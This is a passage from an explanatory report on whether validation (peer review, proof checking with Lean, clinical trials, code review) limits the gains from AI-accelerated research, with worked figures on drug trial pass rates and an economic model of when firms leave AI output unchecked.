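Avasthi (2026) objects to capping submissions at all. She argues that a scientist with AI tools and an automated laboratory may now get from a question to a result in days, while arXiv is setting the pace of science by how much time its volunteers have. She is right that the cap adds no capacity. It also penalises honest misjudgments, because rejected papers count towards it. But without a cap, the volunteers' time would still be limited, and the people who submit most would take more of it. ArXiv calls the rule a stopgap while it improves its tools.

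STOC has gone further in testing what authors know. Each paper submitted for 2027 needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which one of its authors, visible on screen, explains the work. An author may appear on at most five submissions. Submissions carry the authors' names and are open to everyone, which discourages people from sending unfinished drafts and lets referees use AI without breaking confidentiality. The committee of 99 expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules, and STOC's public list shows 1,665.

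STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let referees decide whether to watch each video, since watching all of them once would take roughly 700 hours. Referees may also reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Every author therefore has to make a video, but the committee spends time on it only when someone has doubts.

Other conferences ask authors to help with the reviewing and limit how many papers they can submit. CVPR, a computer vision conference, allows each person at most 25 papers, and only one of those can have no author with the publication record to be a referee. ICLR limits submissions from authors who have never published at a major venue. It also caps everyone at 20 papers, partly to stop newcomers from avoiding the first limit by adding an experienced co-author.

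| Rule | Signal of effort | How authors could get round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv's two papers a month | The submitter chose this paper over others | Co-authors take turns |
| STOC's five papers per author | The authors chose this paper over others | Leave a contributor off the list |
| STOC's public, named submissions | The authors risk their reputations | Outsiders may have no reputation to lose |
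| STOC's video | An author can explain the work | Read out a script written by AI |
| CVPR's limit on papers without a referee | An author has published before and can review | Recruit an experienced co-author |

The video is probably the best of these signals, because it concerns the paper itself and still takes human time when AI has done the research. A cap only shows that the author had to choose. Someone with only two careless papers can submit both, while a productive group with six good ones has to hold some back. Rules based on past publications bring in qualified referees, but they shut out able newcomers for reasons unrelated to their work. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* argues for letting anyone submit and reorganising the review instead. Among other things, it proposes that referees read summaries first, so that most papers take up little of their time.

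### When a proof is correct but nobody understands it

This problem should be easiest to solve in mathematics. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so in principle referees don't need to check whether it is correct. The program can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, however. If referees only checked correctness, machine checking would remove the bottleneck as AI wrote more proofs.

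Even after a proof has been checked, mathematicians may not know why the result is true or what else the method could be used for. STOC's organisers say that AI now lets people solve an important open problem without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. Authors who do this can't answer questions about their own result, so someone else has to work out the explanation.

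In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and colleagues (2026) accept that AI can solve major problems, but they say this use of them harms mathematics because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

Until recently, anyone who solved a famous problem almost certainly understood it, and often had to invent ideas that other people could use. Now someone can get a solution from AI without understanding it. Similarly, when applicants could use AI to tailor their job applications, a tailored application no longer predicted who would finish the job.

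However, a solved problem can be useful before anyone understands the solution. A faster algorithm saves time for users who have never read the proof that it works. A counterexample keeps people from trying to prove something false. Nee and colleagues give the example of FunSearch, which combined AI-written programs with an automatic evaluator to find new constructions of cap sets. These are collections of points with no three in a line. Anyone can check such a construction and build on it without knowing how the AI found it. Understanding can also come later, since a correct proof gives people something definite to study.

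The two sides are partly counting different things. One counts true statements that people can use, and by that measure AI and machine checking have raised throughput enormously. The medallists count ideas that mathematicians can explain and apply elsewhere. That output is limited by the time mathematicians need to understand new results, which AI-written proofs don't shorten by themselves. The first measure seems reasonable for algorithms, but much of pure mathematics has no immediate application, and there the medallists' measure seems closer to the purpose of the work.

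Unread proofs are less dangerous than unpatched software flaws because they do no damage, but it is hard to choose which to read first. A proof checker doesn't distinguish trivial theorems from profound ones, so people still have to judge which results are important, and that work grows with the number of correct results.

The effect on what researchers read is hard to measure. Nee and colleagues cite a study of 41.3 million natural science papers, in which researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. That is more citations per paper, so the extra work was not simply ignored. Yet the range of topics narrowed by almost 5%, and a measure of follow-on engagement fell by 22%. These are correlations, and early AI users may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

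STOC wants authors to do more of the explaining. According to its call for papers, the main ideas have to be clear within the first 10 to 12 pages, and the committee may reject a paper that makes referees reconstruct them. A paper with a correct and important result could be rejected for this, or for a poor video. The loss is limited, though rejection might seem perverse to someone who thinks solved problems are valuable in themselves. The paper will normally already be on arXiv, where anyone can use the result, and its authors miss a chance to present it to a room full of experts.

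## New drugs, where trials in patients are the slow step

Doctors can't prescribe a new drug until it has been tested, whereas people can use a correct theorem before anyone understands it. Nobody can reliably tell from a molecule's structure, or from its effects on animals, whether it will help patients. Companies have to test it in people, which takes years however quickly AI designed the molecule.

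### From target to approval

A drug project usually starts with a target, most often a protein in the body, that researchers think drives the disease. Chemists design a molecule that acts on the target and test it on cells and animals to check that it is safe enough to try in people. The drug then goes through three phases of trials in people. If it passes all three, the company asks a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to approve it.

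AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) reproduces the FDA's rough figures for each phase. The time for molecule design and the costs come from Santoro's article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center.

| Stage | What it tests | Usual time | Average cost of a study | Share that moves on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molecule design | Whether a molecule acts on the target | 4–6 years | Not given | Not given |
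| Phase I, 20–100 people | Safety and dose | Several months | $4 million | 70% |
| Phase II, up to several hundred patients | Whether the drug seems to work | Several months to 2 years | $13 million | 33% |
| Phase III, 300–3,000 patients | Whether it beats the alternative and is safe in large numbers | 1–4 years | $20 million, often far more | 25–30% |

Choosing a target has no typical duration, because researchers may have studied a protein for decades before anyone tries to make a drug for it. Animal safety tests come after molecule design and add more time.

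Multiplying the pass rates gives 0.70 × 0.33 × 0.275, or about 6 approvals for every 100 drugs that enter Phase I. The pass rates are averages over very different diseases, and other sources give different rates for each phase, but the result falls within Santoro's overall range of 5–10%.

The three trials add up to about seven years at their longest, but IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drugmakers, puts the median length of clinical development in 2025 at 10 years. Some of the difference is the regulator's review and repeated trials within a phase. Much of the rest is time between trials, when companies analyse results, raise money and plan the next study. The IQVIA Institute, the company's research arm, reported that those gaps had recently grown by three months.

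### What sets a trial's length

A trial needs enough patients to tell a real effect from chance. For a trial that compares the average result in two equal groups, statisticians use this rule of thumb:

patients per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / effect)²

If a drug shifts the result by half a standard deviation, a measure of how much patients differ from one another, the trial needs 64 patients per group. If it shifts the result by a quarter of a standard deviation, the trial needs 256. These numbers give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size, with a 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there.

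A drug with a large effect can still need a large trial. Takeda's zasocitinib is a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. In its two main trials, about 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12% on placebo. Ten patients per group would usually be enough to detect a difference that big, but nearly 3,000 people took part in the late-stage trials, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). One reason is that companies also have to look for rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, about 3,000 people have to take the drug for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

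Recruiting patients also takes time. Insilico Medicine, a biotech company that uses AI to design drugs, has begun a Phase III trial of rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. It plans to treat about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for a year each. The first patient received the drug in September 2026, and the trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results. Since the last patient needs a year of treatment, this schedule leaves about two years for recruitment. Each centre has to find about seven patients, or one every three and a half months.

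If Insilico doubled the number of centres and each recruited at the same rate, the results would come about a year sooner. But the trial would still take more than a year however many centres it added, because doctors have to follow the last patient for that long.

| What takes time | Whether more staff or money can shorten it |
| --- | --- |
| Recruiting patients | Yes, by opening more centres, until the trials run short of suitable patients |
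| Gaps between trials | Yes, largely, since planning and fundraising fill them |
| Analysing data and writing reports | Yes, and AI can do much of this work |
| Waiting for the outcome | No |
| The number of patients needed | No, although money can pay for more of them |

Biology sets a minimum length for trials. As Shaywitz (2026) points out in *AI in Drug R&D*, no amount of computing can make a neurodegenerative disease progress faster so that researchers learn sooner whether a drug worked. But at least some trials run well above that minimum. In the rentosertib trial, the wait for an outcome accounted for only one of the three years. The IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* calls recruitment the largest opportunity to shorten trials.

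People in the industry disagree about how much AI can help with the part above the minimum. Shaywitz expects it to improve the search for suitable patients and the choice of centres. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor interviewed in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), fears that it will mostly help with statistics and documents, and do little for the negotiations and recruitment at hundreds or thousands of centres. Trial durations so far fit Salehizadeh's view better. Trials got longer in 2025, and recruitment was a large part of the reason.

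### How much time faster discovery saves

Suppose designing a molecule takes five years and clinical development takes ten. If AI makes design five times faster, design takes one year and the total falls from 15 years to 11, a 27% reduction. By Amdahl's law, even instant design would cut the total time by no more than a third.

A fivefold speedup is optimistic, though patients would be glad to have a drug four years earlier. Insilico reports that it went from a target to a finished candidate in about 18 months, a bit over three times as fast as the usual five years, but this is the company's account of its own work. Peter Coveney, who directs a computational science centre at University College London, expects much less. In Scientific Computing World's *Why the AI drug revolution hasn't delivered*, he suggests that AI might in some cases cut the total development time from ten years to nine.

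The companies' own histories are another reason for caution. The 63 companies with AI-enabled drugs in trials took a median of 6.5 years from founding to the start of Phase I, according to a 2026 conference abstract that IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) summarises. They spent some of that time building the AI, so a company's second drug should reach Phase I faster than its first.

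### How AI-designed drugs have done

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group published an early count of how AI-discovered molecules had done in trials. By Santoro's account, it covered about two dozen molecules. In Phase I, 80–90% succeeded, compared with about half historically. In Phase II, about 40% succeeded, which is typical. With so few molecules, three more failures in Phase I would have lowered the success rate there by about 12 percentage points.

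IQVIA's 2026 report makes a better comparison, between AI-enabled drugs at small companies and other drugs at companies of the same kind and size. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, gives the AI group's Phase I success rate over the latest three years as 75%, substantially higher than the other group's. In Phase II the two groups did about equally well. Roland points out that if AI had only helped weak drugs get through Phase I, more of them should have failed in Phase II. The AI group is still small, however, and success rates for the whole industry haven't changed.

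Very few of these drugs have completed Phase II. The conference abstract, presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), counted 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials, of which 60 had completed Phase I and 8 had completed Phase II. These aren't success rates, since many of the drugs were still in their first trial. The count also includes both drugs that AI designed from scratch and drugs for which AI did much less.

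As of 25 November 2026, no regulator had approved an AI-discovered drug, according to *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* (2026), a website that tracks approvals. This is weak evidence against AI, because one would expect no approvals by 2026 whether AI-designed drugs are good or bad. DSP-1181, usually credited as the first AI-designed drug in human trials, entered them in January 2020. Its developers abandoned it in 2022, but even if it had worked, at the median pace of ten years it would not have reached patients until about 2030.

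The drugs nearest to approval owe very different amounts to AI:

| Drug | Disease | Progress | What AI did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Phase III succeeded; FDA decision due in mid-March 2027 | Machine learning, combined with physics simulations, helped assess over 13,000 compounds for a known target |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | In Phase III; results expected in late 2028 or early 2029 | AI optimised an antibody to bind tightly and last longer |
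| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | In Phase III; results expected in October 2029 | Generative AI produced both the target and the molecule |

Zasocitinib is a good drug. In a direct comparison, it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, against 14% for Sotyktu, an approved pill with the same target. But calling it an AI drug exaggerates AI's role. BioPharma Dive reported after the Phase II trial that Nimbus, the company that discovered it, had been working on that target for a decade. Nimbus settled on the compound in 2020, and its head of research, Peter Tummino, doesn't think it should count as the first AI drug to win approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, we will learn little from the approval about whether AI can pick targets.

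Rentosertib is the better test. A lead investigator says nobody had linked its target, a protein called TNIK, to fibrosis before. In a Phase IIa trial with 71 patients, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks on the top dose and fell by 20 on placebo. This is encouraging because lung function normally declines in this disease, but the trial was short and only some of the patients received the top dose. Insilico Medicine (2026) calls the new trial the first Phase III trial of a "generative AI-driven" drug. That wording is careful, because GB-0895 had reached Phase III months earlier.

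A rival drug's Phase III trial shows how much harder the next step is. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports on admilparant, a Bristol Myers Squibb drug for the same disease. The trial enrolled about 1,255 patients in three equal groups and measured lung function after 52 weeks. The lower dose worked, but the higher one didn't reach statistical significance. If Insilico splits its 320 patients into two equal groups, each will have about 160, compared with roughly 420 in the admilparant trial. By the rule of thumb, rentosertib's effect would have to be about 1.6 times as large as admilparant's for the trial to have the same chance of detecting it.

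Early signs that a drug works can also fade. In a Phase II trial of REC-994, from the AI drug company Recursion, brain lesions shrank in 50% of high-dose patients, compared with 28% of those on placebo. Recursion dropped the drug in 2025 after the early result did not hold up. An eczema drug from BenevolentAI was safe but missed its efficacy goals. Verge Genomics used its AI platform to find a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug missed its main efficacy goal. AI-designed molecules can be unsafe too. Schrödinger stopped developing a cancer drug after two patients died from the treatment.

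### What a better Phase I success rate is worth

Pass rates multiply, so improving one phase by a fifth has the same effect on approvals per candidate as improving any other phase by a fifth. The cost is a different matter. With the FDA's pass rates and Santoro's costs, taking $20 million for Phase III, 100 candidates give:

| Change | Approvals | Trial costs | Cost per approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
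| None | 6.4 | $1.77 billion | $279 million |
| Phase I success rises from 70% to 85% | 7.7 | $2.07 billion | $268 million |
| Phase II success rises from 33% to 40% | 7.7 | $1.87 billion | $243 million |
| Twice as many candidates | 12.7 | $3.54 billion | $279 million |

Both improvements raise approvals by about a fifth, but the one in Phase II saves about three times as much money per approval, because a drug that gets through Phase I and then fails in Phase II has used up an expensive trial. The calculation is useful for comparing the rows, but it greatly understates the full cost of a drug, because companies often run several trials per phase and large Phase III trials can cost much more than $20 million. Santoro gives about $2.6 billion per approved drug, including research before the trials and the cost of tying up money for years.

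The gain from Phase I also depends heavily on the usual success rate that AI is compared with. BCG used a historical rate of about half and concluded that AI roughly doubles a drug's overall chance of reaching the market, from 5–10% to 9–18%. If the usual rate is instead 70%, the FDA's figure, then IQVIA's 75% would raise approvals by only 7%, or less than half an approval per 100 candidates. The true gain for small companies is probably in between, since IQVIA considers 75% a big improvement on the rate at similar companies.

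All of this assumes that companies can run as many trials as they like. If they can run only 70 Phase II trials, raising Phase I success to 85% leaves 15 more drugs waiting for Phase II, and approvals stay at 6.4. Companies would save some money by running fewer Phase I trials. Raising Phase II success to 40% still increases approvals to 7.7, because the same 70 trials yield more drugs that work.

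### Why the target matters more than the number of molecules

For most drugs, Phase II is the first test of whether they work, and one common reason they fail is that the target was wrong. Even a molecule that blocks a protein perfectly won't help if that protein doesn't drive the disease.

Suppose a target has a 40% chance of being right, and any one molecule aimed at a right target has a 50% chance of working. A company with one molecule has a 20% chance of success. A second molecule raises that to 30%, and ten raise it to just under 40%, which is the limit however many molecules the company tries. If the company instead finds a target with a 60% chance of being right, a single molecule has a 30% chance of success, the same as two molecules aimed at the first target, but with only one set of trials.

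The industry has mostly been adding molecules for known targets. Shaywitz cites figures from Daphne Koller, founder of the AI drug company insitro, showing that about a quarter of the drug–target pairs in the 2024 pipeline involved 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. The pipeline had nearly doubled in a decade, while the number of new targets entering it each year had fallen sharply. AI could easily make the crowding worse, since it is best at designing another molecule for a well-known target. Most companies in the group that IQVIA studied used AI in this way, and fewer used it to find targets.

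Besides having the wrong target, drugs can fail because too little of the drug reaches the right tissue or because the trial is poorly designed, according to Koller's review of the evidence. A better molecule could fix the tissue problem. It can also be a better medicine even when many other drugs already aim at the same target, as zasocitinib was.

### Whether trials are the real constraint

Medicine hasn't had a surge like the one AI caused in software security, where reports overwhelmed maintainers. According to an industry count cited by IntuitionLabs, the number of AI-designed programmes in trials grew from about two dozen in late 2023 to over 173 in early 2026. But Muscara and Noll (2026), in *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report*, recorded 4,364 company-sponsored trials that finished or reached their main endpoint in 2025 alone. AI-designed drugs are still a small part of the load,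 and trials were slow and expensive long before they arrived. So trials were probably already the bottleneck, and AI has sped up a stage that wasn't holding drugs back much.

A more serious challenge is that the candidates themselves may be too weak. The number of drugs approved each year is the number companies can test multiplied by the share that succeed. Only about 6 in 100 succeed, so that share has far more room to grow. Shaywitz describes a paper he co-wrote, led by Andreas Bender, that compared equal improvements in speed, cost and success at each stage and found that better success around Phase II helped most. IQVIA's *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D* reaches much the same conclusion. It estimates that raising Phase II success from the median to the top quarter saves a company $383 million per approval.

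These two limits are hard to separate, because researchers also learn from trials which targets were right. Koller compares drug development with programming, where programmers find out within seconds whether their code runs. Drug developers may wait years for the equivalent answer. Slow trials therefore delay good candidates and also slow the learning that would produce better ones.

#### Could AI raise Phase II success?

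The data so far show no improvement, but they mostly cover molecules that AI designed for known targets. Whether AI can choose better targets is a separate question. Rentosertib is one of the few drugs far enough along to help answer it, though even a clear success in 2029 would be only one case.

Limited data is a reason to expect slow progress. To learn which targets drive a disease, AI needs data on how human cells and tissues respond to changes within them. Koller argues that even datasets with hundreds of millions of cells cover few kinds of change in few kinds of cell. Measurements from different laboratories also often don't match. Shaywitz notes that public databases list more than a million molecules known to act on some biological target but only a few thousand marketed drugs, so AI has few examples of molecules that became drugs.

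Koller thinks this can improve before researchers have a complete model of human biology. She wants them to collect data on particular diseases and build models for those. Robert Nelsen, another investor Axios asked, also expects AI to transform the industry once it has better cell and population data. That seems plausible, though each improvement in target choice will still take years to show up in trial results.

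#### Could regulators and trial designers shorten the wait?

Regulators have been trying to speed up the process. The FDA gave zasocitinib a priority review, which takes about six months instead of the usual ten. In July 2026 it gave Fast Track status, which allows more frequent contact with the agency, to an Insilico drug for mesothelioma, a cancer. The FDA has also issued draft guidance on how companies may use AI in their applications, and Japan's regulator has appointed a chief AI technology officer.

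These reforms mostly speed up paperwork. Four months saved on a priority review is about 3% of a ten-year development, and the gaps between trials have recently grown by three months, which would cancel most of that saving. Total development time in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade, but drugs that finished that year had spent most of their time under older rules, so this doesn't prove the reforms useless.

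Changing what a trial measures could save more time. If Insilico could judge rentosertib after 12 weeks instead of 52, the results would come about nine months sooner, which is a quarter of the trial's planned length. But a 12-week improvement may not last, as Recursion found with its own early signal. Before regulators accept an early measurement, researchers have to show that it predicts the later outcome, which means following many patients until both are known. Shaywitz, who worked on this at the drug company Merck, says it took a great deal of work to persuade even a company to drop its own drug based on such a measurement, and that persuading a regulator is much harder.

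Choosing patients better could reduce the number a trial needs. Suppose a drug helps only half of patients, and a test can identify them in advance. Enrolling only those patients doubles the average effect, so by the rule of thumb the trial needs a quarter as many people. The company must test two volunteers to find one who qualifies, but it still needs only half as many volunteers as before. This reduction comes from knowing more about the disease, and AI could help find such tests if the data existed.

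Funding that knowledge is another problem. A company can patent a molecule it invents and keep most of the profit, but if it spends years proving that an early measurement predicts who will recover, its competitors can use that measurement in their own trials. Shaywitz therefore thinks that disease foundations, governments or groups of companies may have to pay for the work.

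## Whether AI can take over the validation as well

In all four fields, AI has sped up generation much more than validation. If it later sped up validation too, validation would be only a temporary bottleneck, and the constraint would move again. In the three-stage example, raising validation capacity from 15 units a day to 150 would raise output to 40, the limit set by deployment. If AI also increased deployment capacity, output could reach 100.

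Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Most people can check a completed sudoku in a couple of minutes, however long it took to solve. Anyone who thinks validation will stay scarce therefore has to explain why AI won't learn to do it.

### An economic argument that validation will stay scarce

The most detailed explanation comes from Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can work independently across many kinds of task.) They compare two costs for every task in the economy. One is the cost of having AI do it:

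cost of automating = complexity of the task / (computing power × knowledge available to the AI)

The knowledge includes published research and companies' private data. Computing power and knowledge both keep growing, so this cost keeps falling. Doubling the computing power halves the cost.

The other is the cost of having a person validate the result:

cost of human validation = validator's wage × time until the outcome is clear / validator's experience

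Finding out whether a result is good can take milliseconds, as with a compiler error, or years, as with an investment in a start-up. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost, even if the check itself takes minutes, because the validator has to answer for the result during that time. Experienced people can often judge sooner, which lowers the cost.

A firm then makes two comparisons. It uses AI if that costs less than a worker, and it pays for validation if that costs less than the most it would spend on safety for the task. This gives four zones:

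| | Validation is affordable | Validation costs too much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI is cheaper than a worker | Safe industrial zone: AI does the work and people check it | Runaway risk zone: AI does the work and nobody checks it |
| A worker is cheaper than AI | Artisan zone: people do work that others can check | Pure tacit zone: people do work that is hard to check |

Cheaper computing moves tasks from the bottom row to the top but not from the right column to the left, so tasks in the bottom right end up in the runaway risk zone.

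To see why a firm would use AI there, suppose a task costs $100 with a worker and $10 with AI, and validating the AI's work costs $250. Validated AI costs $260, so the firm would rather keep the worker. Suppose also that unvalidated AI causes an average of $150 of harm per task and the worker causes none. If the firm had to pay for all the harm, unvalidated AI would cost it $160, and it would still keep the worker. But if other people bear four-fifths of the harm, the firm pays $10 for the AI and $30 for its share of the harm, so it switches to unvalidated AI. The total cost to everyone rises from $100 to $160. Catalini and colleagues therefore want laws that make firms pay for more of the harm.

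They summarise the danger as a "measurability gap", which is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can affordably validate. They point out that this number can understate the problem. If AI can do half of all tasks and people can validate only the other half, the gap is zero, but nobody validates any of the AI's work.

They also expect validation to get more expensive over time, because people gain experience partly by doing routine work that AI is taking over. In the simplest version of the model, experience eventually becomes proportional to practice, so halving practice halves experience and doubles the cost of each validation if wages stay the same. Each correction an expert makes can also become training data that helps AI take over more of the expert's job. To replace the lost practice, they want society to put time and money into realistic simulations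 where people can train.

### Whether human biology limits validation

Catalini and colleagues call human validation "biologically bottlenecked" and conclude that this limits the value people can get from AI. Their formula gives only limited support for this conclusion, because although biology affects how quickly people learn, wages depend on the labour market, and the time until an outcome is clear depends on the task and the available instruments. They accept that better monitoring tools would shorten that time.

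The claim is also partly true by definition. Once a program can do a check, they count it as part of the AI's work rather than as validation. Validation is then whatever still needs a person, however little that is. Suppose a result takes people 100 hours to check and AI takes over 99 of them. The last hour still needs a person, but the same people can now check a hundred times as many results.

The model undervalues unvalidated work. Suppose AI does 100 units of work, 90% of it serves its purpose, and people validate 30 units. The model counts those 30 units as productive and 10% of the other 70, or 7 units, as waste. The remaining 63 units are good but add nothing to output because no one validated them. But a company that merges unreviewed code still benefits from the code that works. The model also counts people's routine work in full without validation, although people make mistakes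 too.

So the model probably exaggerates how tightly human validation limits the economy. The argument about incentives is stronger because it requires only that, for some tasks, validation costs more than the firm will pay and somebody else bears much of the harm.

Catalini and colleagues consider AI validators, whose cost falls as computing gets cheaper. They call AI-led validation an illusion because the AI doing the work and the AI checking it may miss the same errors. They assume this problem is large but don't measure it. How scarce validation stays therefore depends on how well AI does it, which varies greatly from task to task.

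### Which checks suit AI

Four properties of a validation task affect how much of it AI can take over:

| Task | Is there a precise test? | How long does the result take? | Does the test cover what matters? | Who answers for a mistake? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security: confirming a reported flaw | Yes, if someone can write a demonstration attack | Minutes to hours | Partly. It shows that the flaw is real but not whether it is worth fixing | The maintainers and companies that rely on the program |
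| Software: reviewing a new feature | Partly. Tests cover the cases somebody thought of | Minutes | Partly. Tests don't show whether the code is easy to maintain | The team that runs the program |
| Science: checking a formal proof | Yes | Minutes to days | It covers correctness but not importance | The authors |
| Medicine: testing whether a drug works | Yes, a trial with a goal set in advance | Months to years | Mostly, though rare harms may appear later | The company and the regulator |

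AI can take over validation most easily when a quick, precise test covers everything that matters and a mistake does little harm. Better AI can improve some of these conditions, for example by writing more tests or by building the demonstration attack that a security report lacks. It can do much less when a test has to wait for a disease that progresses slowly. A precise test isn't enough on its own, since a drug trial has one of the most precise tests in the table and is still the slowest.

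### Proof checkers

Mathematics comes closest to the ideal case. No mathematician can personally check every result they rely on, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013, was built to relieve it. A person or an AI writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. The kernel rejects any proof with an invalid step, no matter who wrote it or how convincing it looks.

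Until recently, translating a long proof into Lean took people years. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has led an effort since 2024 to do this for Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Claude agents produced a complete Lean proof in 11 days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the Lean proof had 13 million lines and that Buzzard compiled it himself. Anthropic says people wrote none of the Lean code except the one-line statement of the theorem.

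Unlike Fermat's theorem, the Riemann hypothesis had no proof until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released one he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that it gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean and no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At one line a second without a break, a person would need more than six months to read the code.

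The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks, which follow questions that Buzzard had posted eight days earlier:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
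2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file containing only Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, which addresses the worry that Lean's own logic might have a flaw.

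Only the first check needs a mathematician's judgment, and it covers a short statement instead of 17 million lines. Machine checking has therefore largely removed the bottleneck for correctness, though mathematicians still have to work out the ideas in the proof.

Somebody has to read the formal statement, because a proof checker does not check whether the definitions are the intended ones. Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the square of an odd number is odd. "Odd" should be defined as n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. Then n² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is odd, and Lean accepts the proof. If they accidentally leave out the "+ 1", n² = 2(2k²), which also fits the faulty definition. Lean still accepts the proof because every step is valid, but the theorem is now about even numbers.

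How much a person must read to check a formal statement depends on the theorem. Most people can understand the statement of Fermat's theorem, but it takes an expert to confirm a formal version of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the number of edges one must follow between corners of a many-dimensional solid. Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* calls the conjecture one of the two big open problems in optimization. OpenAI's disproof of it passed Lean's proof check in November.

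A reader also has to compare the formal statement with what the authors announce. In December, OpenAI posted six papers disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. They show that a space can have the same overall shape as a four-dimensional sphere, in the loose sense used in topology, but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. But GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers also say infinitely many such spaces exist. The proof of one counterexample doesn't establish that.

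AI can also help check proofs written in ordinary language. On the day Alpöge released his code, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis. Torres writes that readers using AI reported problems in it within hours, which may have saved referees months of work. One error is enough to reject a proof, but if the AI had found none, nobody could have concluded that the draft was correct, because that requires confidence in every step.

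### When an older program supplies the answers

Most software has no formal statement of what it should do. Rewriting an existing program in a new language is a partial exception, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Engineers can give both versions the same input and compare the results. Any difference is a bug or a deliberate change. Tests written for the old version also work on the new one, as long as they check only what the program does, not how its code is organised. An AI agent can then rewrite a piece, run the comparison, correct its mistakes and repeat, without a person reading every line.

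Comparing a rewritten program's results with the original's reveals only the differences that the chosen inputs trigger. If one input in 10,000 causes a difference, engineers need about 30,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it. The same arithmetic applies to rare side effects in drug trials, but a computer may get through 30,000 inputs in minutes. More seriously, the comparison can't detect bugs copied from the old program or show whether people can maintain the new code. A new feature has no older version to compare it with, so fast AI rewrites are only weak evidence that AI can validate new work.

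### AI code reviewers

For new features, teams increasingly ask AI to review the code. GitHub, where many teams keep their code, reports in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* that its Copilot reviewer now does more than one in five of the reviews there and comments in 71% of its reviews. GitHub measures whether developers like the comments and whether they fix the problems before merging. These figures can show that the comments are useful, but not how many bugs the AI misses. GitHub also tests the reviewer on known bugs, but the post doesn't give the results.

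Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. They divided each project's history into a period before AI review, a period with AI that only commented on the code, and a period with AI agents that could also look up other files and run tools. They then sorted the projects by how they had adopted AI:

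| Adoption | Share of projects | Days of review per 1,000 lines before AI | The same with agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradual | 46% | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Early and heavy, before agents | 22% | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Rapid, once agents arrived | 32% | 10.4 | 5.9 |

Review got faster in the first and third groups, but the change in the second was too small to be statistically significant. All three ended up at a similar speed, so AI may mostly have helped slow projects catch up. Dividing review time by the number of lines also overstates the speedup if changes get bigger. A two-day review counts as 10 days per 1,000 lines for a 200-line change, but 5 for a 400-line change. Some of the speedup is probably real, though, because the share of reviews lasting more than two days also fell.

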